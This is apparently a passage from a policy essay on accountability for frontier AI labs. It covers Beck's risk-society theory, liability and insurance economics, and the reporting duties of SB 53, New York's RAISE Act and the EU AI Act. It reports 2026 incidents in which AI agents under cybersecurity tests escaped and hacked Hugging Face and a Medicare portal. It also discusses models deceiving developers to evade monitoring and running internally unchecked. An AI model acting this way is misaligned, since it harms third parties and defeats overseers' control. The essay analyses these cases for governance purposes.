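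White and Lidskog also cite research in which AI professionals would not accept full responsibility for their systems and presented themselves as mediators between users, regulators and the technology. They use the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the legal and social blame when an automated system fails. Irregular was in a similar position, as a small firm that took much of the blame for tests of much larger companies' models. But Irregular did make the error, whereas an operator may be blamed for a machine that nobody could have stopped in time.

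White and Lidskog describe regulation as fragmented too, with engineers, governments, standards bodies and companies' ethical codes each covering part of the problem. Their account is close to Beck's picture of scattered responsibilities. They want everyone involved to be more modest about what they know, to study how AI fails in real settings, and to limit in advance the damage it could do there. This is a useful reminder that even a secretive laboratory does not know everything about its own models. But it does little to excuse the Irregular tests, because checking whether a test machine could reach the internet did not require understanding a neural network.

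Følstad and Brandtzaeg apply Beck's theory to AI in *Risk Society and AI*, a position paper written for a workshop in April 2025 and listed by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation. They see three parallels. First, the risks of AI cross borders and reach all levels of society. Second, these risks are diffuse and hard to predict, as the effect of language models on schools and universities was. Third, neither the responsible actors nor the victims form a clearly marked group. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are well defined, they write, but countless other companies offer similar services or build on those companies' models.

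The paper concludes that people should judge the trustworthiness of AI for society as a whole, as well as system by system, and that researchers should share their questions, data and analyses openly so that the public can see that someone is studying the risks. This open research would still need the test records, which the laboratories hold. The paper presents an argument but no new data, and it leaves out organised irresponsibility and relations of definition, the parts of Beck's work most directly relevant to closed laboratories.

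The third parallel works for harms with many contributors. If AI slowly weakens the job prospects of an entire profession, thousands of employers and dozens of software companies will have contributed, and no one could tell which of them caused a particular person to lose a job. This resembles the valley with the glassworks. The parallel fails when an agent breaks into a server, because there is one model, one developer and one victim.

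### The case against the theory

It should be easy to find out who caused an incident in frontier AI, because a handful of named companies build the models and can record what an agent does. Anthropic could search 141,006 runs and find the ones that had touched real organisations, whereas no such record links a molecule in someone's lungs to the chimney it came from. Companies have also admitted fault. OpenAI apologised in Sydney, Lahav spoke of an error, and Anthropic, by writing "us", accepted a share of the blame for the misunderstanding. If organised irresponsibility means that nobody can find out who caused an incident, these incidents are evidence against it.

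The objection has two weaknesses. First, the records help only those who can see them. Hugging Face caught its intruder but did not know whose it was until OpenAI got in touch. Second, Beck argued that people can be in charge and still act with impunity, not that responsibilities could not be assigned. An admission of fault ends that impunity only if it leads to consequences, and Martin noted in August that significant questions of legal liability were still open.

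This defence comes close to making the theory impossible to refute, because a laboratory fits the theory whether it denies fault, which is evading responsibility, or admits fault and carries on as before, which is responsibility as impunity. Beck wanted social theory to risk refutation, and he spoke of "historical falsification criteria". But his examples are changes of a whole era, such as the collapse of a social order that rested on religious authority, and nobody could use those to judge four AI companies. He also conceded that old and new arrangements overlap, so that rival theories can all find support. Mythen (2001) adds in *Living Dangerously?* that Beck often describes a possible scenario in the present tense, as if it were already happening. A reader can't always tell what he is claiming about the world as it is.

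A fair test of Beck's claim therefore requires stating in advance what should not normally happen if he is right. Suppose that after an incident an outside body obtained the full records, decided how far the laboratory and its contractor were each at fault, and made them compensate the victims, without requiring the victims to prove how the model worked. One such case would be an exception, but if this became the normal outcome under the present rules, organised irresponsibility would be a poor description of frontier AI. Beck would have been right about where the problem lay if this became normal only after lawmakers had changed who must prove what.

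Beck's account also implies that accountability should weaken as more parties contribute to a harm, and the incidents of 2026 allow a rough check. OpenAI itself ran the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It published a technical report on the first case and apologised before a parliamentary inquiry over the second. Google, which worked through the contractor Irregular, said nothing in public until a newspaper asked. This difference fits Beck's account, but it may have other causes. Hugging Face and the Australian government could attract public attention in a way that three unnamed companies could not, and the attack on Hugging Face was more serious. Anthropic's case is evidence against Beck's account, since Anthropic used the same contractor as Google but announced its breaches itself.

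## Liability, insurance and who pays for harm

Australian taxpayers, rather than OpenAI, paid most of the cost of the Medicare break-in. A company has little financial reason to prevent harm that others pay for. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, makes the company that caused the harm pay for it. A company that expects to pay for its accidents will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without an official having to specify which ones.

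This works only if victims can find out who harmed them and the company can afford to pay.

### How much care a laboratory will pay for

Let *c* be the amount a laboratory spends on care, *p*(*c*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Society bears both the spending and the loss, so it does best when the laboratory chooses the *c* that minimises

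*c* + *p*(*c*)*L*.

A laboratory that considers only its own money minimises

*c* + *p*(*c*) · *q* · min(*L*, *W*).

Here *q* is the chance that someone traces the harm to the laboratory and makes it pay, and *W* is the most it can pay. The term min(*L*, *W*) is the smaller of *L* and *W*. If *q* is 1 and *W* is at least as large as *L*, the two formulas are identical, and the laboratory's selfish choice is also best for society. Otherwise the laboratory counts only part of the loss and spends too little.

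Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Society's expected loss falls by $5 billion, so the safeguard is well worth its price. But a laboratory that can pay at most $100 billion reduces its own expected payment by only $0.5 billion, so it will not spend $2 billion on the safeguard, even if everyone would know who had caused the disaster. The laboratory would need to be able to pay at least $400 billion before the safeguard made financial sense.

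Now suppose that a $1 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $40 million loss from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and that the laboratory can afford the whole loss. If victims always trace the harm to the laboratory, the safeguard cuts its expected liability by $2 million, so the laboratory buys it. If secrecy means that victims trace the harm only one time in four, the safeguard cuts expected liability by $0.5 million, less than its price, so secrecy alone leads the laboratory to go without it.

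A laboratory can also save more money through secrecy than by taking care. If victims always trace harm to the laboratory, it expects to pay $4 million in damages without the safeguard. Buying the safeguard reduces its total cost to $3 million, while keeping quiet and not buying it reduces the cost to $1 million. Raising damages alone would not solve this problem, because larger damages also make concealment more valuable.

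Both examples are invented, but Anthropic has published figures that give some idea of *W*. In late October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. With that much to lose, Anthropic would save about $0.66 billion from the safeguard in the first example, still far less than the safeguard costs. The company might raise more by selling shares, since CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts its expected value above $1 trillion. But the shares would probably lose much of their value after a catastrophe, when victims needed the money. Anthropic has also committed to buying about $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, so its suppliers might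 compete with victims for whatever money was left.

The known break-ins of 2026 are closer to the second example. Anthropic could compensate three hacked organisations many times over, so its ability to pay matters less than whether the victims find out what happened and can prove it.

### Strict liability

In most accident claims in the United States, the victim must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety standards for AI laboratories already have legal force, because a court may treat them as evidence of reasonable practice. A company that publicly commits to a standard strengthens the case that reasonable care requires it. This helps victims, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The paper adds that openness lowers a responsible developer's exposure to claims. That is plausible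 for a company with good records, but a careless company has an incentive to disclose less.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to remove the need to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law applies strict liability to such activities, so whoever undertakes them must pay for any resulting harm, even after taking reasonable precautions. The law reserves this treatment for uncommon activities that create large risks despite care.

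Strict liability would have helped the organisations whose systems AI agents entered in 2026, because they would not have had to show which network setting or monitoring rule a competent laboratory would have used. They would still have had to show whose agent it was. Strict liability also does not help victims recover damages from a company that lacks the money to pay them.

The main dispute is over harm done by customers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers that join a private oversight scheme from accident claims over users' misuse of their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to remain liable even if they comply with safety law. But even the *Framework* would leave developers liable for harm from their own use of models. Strict liability is therefore easiest to justify for internal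 deployment, because the company chooses the task, the safeguards and the network connection, and no customer is involved.

Strict liability could discourage laboratories from testing for dangerous abilities, because a company that never tested its model for hacking could not have an accident in a hacking test. But the company would still be liable for any harm the untested model did in ordinary use. Strict liability would also give laboratories a reason to check that their test environments are sealed.

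### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's more unusual proposal is for courts to charge a company for the risk of an AI catastrophe when it causes a smaller accident that it can pay for. His reason, given in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in current American law, which requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, the money a court adds to compensation to punish or deter.

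The first invented example shows how this could work. Without the safeguard, there is a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss, of which the laboratory could not pay $900 billion, so the expected unpaid loss is $9 billion. Suppose the same practice also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident. If a court would add $90 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the laboratory expects to pay an extra $9 billion. The safeguard halves the risk of catastrophe, so with it the court would add only $45 billion, and the expected extra payment would fall by $4.5 billion. Adding the $0.5 billion that the safeguard already saved the laboratory brings its total saving to $5 billion, which equals the full benefit to society, so the laboratory would now buy the safeguard.

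No court has the numbers this calculation needs. Someone would have to estimate the chance that a small accident could have been a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by large factors. In the Hugging Face case, a judge would have to decide how likely the same practices were to end in something far worse. The charge could also exceed what the company can pay. If the chance of a small accident were 5 per cent instead of 10, the court would need to add $180 billion, which is more than the laboratory has.

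Weil also recognises that such damages might lead a company to work hard to prevent the small accidents that would serve as warnings, while doing little about the catastrophic risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he answered that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one. A company would then pay most for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. This improves the incentive but makes the court's task even harder, and a company could still avoid damages by hiding the accident.

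Other specialists, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, give liability a smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem. He is right that a company facing the full cost of the harm it causes would have reason to find precautions no regulator had thought of. But for catastrophes, his scheme needs a court to estimate the same risk that a regulator would struggle to measure, so giving liability the smaller role looks safer. Ordinary compensation seems adequate for break-ins like those of 2026, provided that victims learn of them.

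### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A government could instead require a laboratory to buy insurance before it builds or uses dangerous models. Because the laboratory would pay the premium every year, whether or not anything went wrong, it could not escape the cost by going bankrupt. In the first example, installing the safeguard would cut the fair premium for $400 billion of cover by $2 billion, which is exactly what the safeguard costs. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil favours insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous abilities.

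Nobody sells anything close to $400 billion of cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, less than a thousandth of that amount. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can help a company set money aside, but unless it passes some of the risk to outside insurers, victims have no more money to claim than before.

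The United States faced a similar shortage in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at a price electricity companies could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. Under the scheme that developed, each reactor's operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund. The law caps their total liability, and Congress decides what to do about any loss above the cap.

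Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports something similar for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that do not involve a product. It recommends strict liability that is capped and falls only on the developer. If a laboratory and a contractor such as Irregular both had a part in an accident, the victim would then not have to work out how to divide the blame.

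A cap on liability weakens the incentive to prevent harm. If the law limited the laboratory's liability to $50 billion in the first example, the safeguard would save it only $0.25 billion, half as much as before. Victims or taxpayers would bear the rest of the loss, which amounts to a subsidy for the industry. The common fund partly offsets the weaker incentive, because it gives every operator a reason to want the others to be careful. AI laboratories could monitor one another only if they shared information that they now keep from competitors.

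CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would suit AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, whereas customers have built AI models into millions of business processes. One faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. This is a strong objection to using the scheme for faults in released models, but a weaker one for internal accidents. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an insurer could identify them all, though it could not easily find out which models they were running.

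Insurers need to know what precautions a customer takes if premiums are to encourage care. Otherwise, the customer may become careless once it has cover, a problem known as moral hazard. The riskiest companies are also the keenest to buy. The broker Gallagher Re, in an analysis cited by CSIS, found that restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Experience with cyber insurance is another reason to doubt that premiums will encourage care. In research that CSIS describes, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, seldom enforced serious security requirements, and may have helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

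### Beck's insurance test

Beck's practical test for whether a country had become a risk society was whether private insurers still covered the hazards its industries produced. He valued insurers' judgment because they lose money when they are wrong. An engineer may say that a nuclear plant is safe, but an insurer that refuses to cover it evidently does not believe the danger is small enough to price.

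In its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. CSIS describes an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria of insurability outright. Those three include the limit on the largest possible loss and the requirement that insurers know enough about what they cover.

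Insurers have also begun to exclude much smaller risks. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026:

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
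| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms define generative AI broadly. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition as covering any learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it might refuse a claim merely because the other side alleged that AI was involved. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators reportedly approved over 80 per cent of requests. In July Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

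Insurers that file for an AI exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to adopt it. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) advised businesses that cyber or property policies might still cover some AI losses, though the law firm has clients who would benefit if they did. A few specialist insurers also sell cover for AI failures, usually with limits of $25 million to $50 million.

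Beck's test does not distinguish between insurers that decline a risk because one accident could ruin them and insurers that decline it because they have no past claims from which to calculate a price. Insurers can overcome the lack of data with time. They excluded many computer-related losses from ordinary policies in the 2000s and 2010s, then built a separate cyber market as they collected data on breaches. An exclusion for libel by a chatbot provides little evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

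Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle challenged Beck more directly in a 2004 study of how insurers responded to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. They found that insurers often take on risks they cannot calculate, and that after the attacks the industry adjusted its prices and terms and sought government help instead of permanently abandoning the risk. The American government agreed in 2002 to share catastrophic terrorism losses, as Britain had done in 1993 after bombings in London. Private cover stopped and later resumed, partly because the state took on the largest losses.

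This weakens Beck's claim that the limit of private insurance marks the beginning of a new kind of society. A more useful question is who bears the loss above that limit. For a nuclear accident, the law at least defines where the operators' liability stops. For an AI catastrophe, the laboratory would pay until its money ran out, and the victims or the state would bear the rest without anyone having agreed to it.

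### Claims, settlements and enforcement

The largest payment so far went to copyright owners. According to CSIS, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement and is paying it from its own funds. The case shows that liability can cost a laboratory a large sum when many claimants have a recognised legal right and can prove what the company used.

Business customers have limited protection. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Both companies promise to cover customers against some intellectual-property claims, but CSIS reports that this does not cover harms such as bodily injury, defamation or AI-driven cyberattacks. A customer that pays $100,000 a year and suffers a $5 million loss might have to bear $4.9 million itself.

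Outsiders never accepted those terms, so the limit does not bind them, but they also have no contract to enforce. Even a well-known technology company that has identified the culprit can be left waiting for records and help. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of its agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed by the time of the CSIS study.

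European law would not clearly offer a better remedy. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised rules on defective products now cover software and AI, but they allow only individuals to claim compensation, not organisations such as Hugging Face. They would also be hard to apply to a model that no customer had received.

American states have focused on protecting consumers. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Bernard and Hendrix, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), note that the complaints share long identical passages and resemble earlier claims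 against Meta. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private cases were already under way, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built strong age-specific protections and would continue to improve them.

The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* reports that they also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management. No court has tested the allegations yet. A penalty would give OpenAI a reason to take more care, but, like a fine under a disclosure statute, it would not normally compensate an organisation that an AI agent had hacked.

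The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, is investigating the industry more widely. It opened its inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legally binding document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported.

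These powers could increase *q*, because the FTC can obtain records that a victim might never see. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers should be liable for hacks that result from their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests. He said that logs showed the systems following instructions, which would make it harder for a company to claim that an agent acted alone. But the FTC's authority concerns unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A false promise to ChatGPT's users fits that description more easily than a break-in at an Australian government agency.

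Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Its S-1 devoted 69,800 words to risks to investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second kind of prospectus. By 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and set no date for the testimony.

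## What the law makes laboratories disclose about internal use

An organisation that never learns whose model harmed it cannot claim compensation. Laws that make laboratories report on their internal use of models could help, provided the reports reach someone who can act on them. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires some reporting of this kind.

### California and New York

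The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only very large training runs reach. A company that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

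Catastrophic risk is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

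SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company may set "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

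The public never sees these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. The company must publish a separate report on each new model, but only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Lending a model to a contractor such as Irregular for testing does not count as deployment. A laboratory could therefore use a model internally for a year and have outsiders test it without publishing a report.

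New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the first version's main provisions with text that closely follows SB 53. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

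New York is stricter in several ways. A company has 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It can change the three-month schedule for its summaries only if the state agrees. Large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will supervise them. That office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without new legislation. However, California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, and New York's final RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

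The amendment also weakened RAISE by lowering its maximum penalties. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on companies whose models have "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

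Whether the Act covers internal use depends on how one reads several provisions together. An AI system comes under the Act when its provider puts it into service, which includes "own use", while the rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, a model should count as placed on the market if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Engineers usually have to connect a model to tools and company data before it can do useful work, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most models in operational internal use.

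The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, a model made for a safety experiment, but not one that helps develop the next commercial product. They note that the exemption's boundaries were untested when they wrote in January 2026.

The Code requires companies to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. But for a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the office to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. This fits poorly with their reading of the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on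 the market, the detailed report should be due for internal models too. Without that report, the office would learn how the company generally manages risk but not what a particular internal model can do.

### The duties compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
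| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Does internal use trigger a duty? | Yes | Yes | Probably, once the model is part of a working system |
| What the company reports about it | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | The same, plus registration every two years | Safety framework; detailed model report if the model counts as on the market |
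| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Framework; report on each released model; yearly anonymised incident figures from 2027 | The same, with yearly figures from 2028, and a list of registered developers | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
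| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. At that rate it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3 per cent of its revenue would be about $138 million for 2025 and about $1 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

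Both state laws require every frontier developer to report serious incidents, but their civil penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. RAISE expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so an organisation that lost money because a laboratory failed to report could not use the Act to recover the loss.

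### Whether the break-ins of 2026 had to be reported

Short deadlines help only if the company must report the incident. Both state laws use the term "critical safety incident", which covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and certain kinds of deception by a model.

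The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only category that might apply. For that category to apply, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, but that exception might not apply here because OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not to deceive. The company would still have to conclude that the agents had deceived it, and they might only have gone unnoticed. The Medicare breach fits the definition even less well.

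OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had qualified and both laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report it to state officials in New York by 15 August and in California by 27 August. It actually emailed Services Australia on 10 September. However, neither law requires the developer or the officials to notify the victim. The officials may pass a report to other parts of government, but an Australian agency would have heard from them only if they chose to tell it.

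The first version of RAISE might have worked better here. According to National Law Review, its reportable incidents could include a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which seems to cover agents that break out of a closed test and enter another company's servers. When the legislature adopted California's definition, it gave up some early warnings, but companies gained a single definition to follow in both states.

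Europe's Code has a wider list of reportable incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, which a signatory must first report within five days. Kwon and Casper note that the duty applies throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it. The attack on Hugging Face could be such a breach, though a company might argue that the Code covers only breaches of its own security. A minor intrusion like the one in Australia might not be serious enough. As under the American laws, the report goes to officials, so the victim is no better off.

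Another provision of RAISE bears on Beck's argument about scattered responsibility. It states that nothing in the Act prevents a large developer from claiming that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. The legislature explicitly preserved this defence, which developers could presumably have used anyway, but did not say how to divide the blame. Both choices are notable given the Irregular incidents, in which each party could point to someone else's mistake.

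### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that can leave internal models unsupervised. The first is that the laws are unclear about which internal uses they cover. Both American statutes refer to using a model "extensively" in house, but neither defines the word.

A company might have 20 researchers spend a week using a new model to find errors in training code. A month later, 300 engineers might be using it every day, and soon afterwards it might run overnight as an agent with access to the company's servers. The company might call the first stage testing and the last stage extensive use, but it could also argue that everything before release was research. The law does not specify whether the classification should depend on the number of users, the hours of use or the model's permissions.

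This gap is narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest. The word "extensively" appears only in the provision about reviewing risk before a decision, so a company could not escape its duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries by claiming that its use was limited. But it has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and its own framework largely determines when it makes them. Vague wording can therefore delay a model's first assessment, and therefore the first summary.

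RAISE's geographic reach is somewhat uncertain. It covers models that operate even partly in New York, so it would probably cover a model that employees use in a Manhattan office. It would not cover a model that a company develops and uses entirely in California, at least until customers in New York get access to it.

### Assessments that go out of date

The second gap arises because companies assess a model at one moment and then keep changing it. An internal model has no customers who need stable versions, so the company may give it new training, tools and permissions at any time.

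Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed important. Both state laws let the company set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. The state will eventually receive the next summary, but it may describe an assessment of an earlier version of the system.

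To avoid this, Europe's Code links new assessments to events. A company must update its model report if the model's abilities change materially, for instance because the model gets more tools or more computing power while it runs. This is a better trigger than a fixed schedule, but the company still judges whether a change is material, and ten small changes could each fall below the threshold but together amount to a large one.

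Even an honest summary delivered on time can miss the dangerous period. OpenAI let its tests continue after the security alert of 27 June, and the agents attacked Hugging Face about two weeks later. A company that reported at the end of each quarter would have written one summary three days after the alert and the next about eleven weeks after the attack. It would probably have included the alert in the first summary only if someone had already recognised its importance.

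Officials receive summaries and not the test results behind them, so more frequent reporting would not solve the whole problem. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information about internal use a company must disclose. Two laboratories with the same risks could therefore send very different accounts, which officials would have trouble comparing.

Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives companies a reason to be accurate, though an official would usually need other evidence to discover that a summary was wrong.

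### Regulators who do not know what to ask about

The third gap is that a regulator cannot demand details of a system it does not know about. The clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. The Senate referred it to the commerce committee, and it was still a proposal when Kwon and Casper analysed it in January 2026.

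The bill would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Companies developing advanced AI would have to give the department code, training data and model weights on request. The evaluations would look for dangers that can arise inside a company, including scheming by models and loss of human control. As written, the bill would give the government much more information than the summaries that California and New York require.

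A company might train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and use it only to automate its own research. The bill arguably requires the company to take part in the programme, provided that such research counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce. But the company has to hand over materials only on request, and the department has no reason to request them if it does not know about the model. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying. Because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, the ban does not apply to a model the company keeps to itself. Kwon and Casper conclude that the company could run such a system for years without detection, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

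This argument is strongest for a company that officials have never heard of. The leading laboratories are well known, so the department could ask each of them for a list of every large model it is running. The Federal Trade Commission has already sent OpenAI and Anthropic broad demands for documents without first naming every system it was asking about. Checking the answers would be harder, because officials have no independent way to tell whether a laboratory has left a model off its list.

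Through registration, New York will know which companies to contact and whom to write to at each, and it will publish a list of registered companies. The registration form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but doesn't include a list of models. The new office could perhaps use its power to make rules to require one.

### Confidential reports and federal pre-emption

The public will have little opportunity to judge how well the state laws work. Both laws exempt companies' incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly incident reports from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must start a year later. These reports will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. A reader may learn, for example, that officials reviewed five incidents, but not whether one laboratory was responsible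 for all of them.

Some of this confidentiality keeps useful details from attackers and competitors, and it may lead companies to write more frankly. But the laws keep a whole report confidential even if only one paragraph is sensitive. SB 53 lets a company remove sensitive passages from published documents but requires it to explain what kind of information it removed and why. The legislature could have done the same for incident reports.

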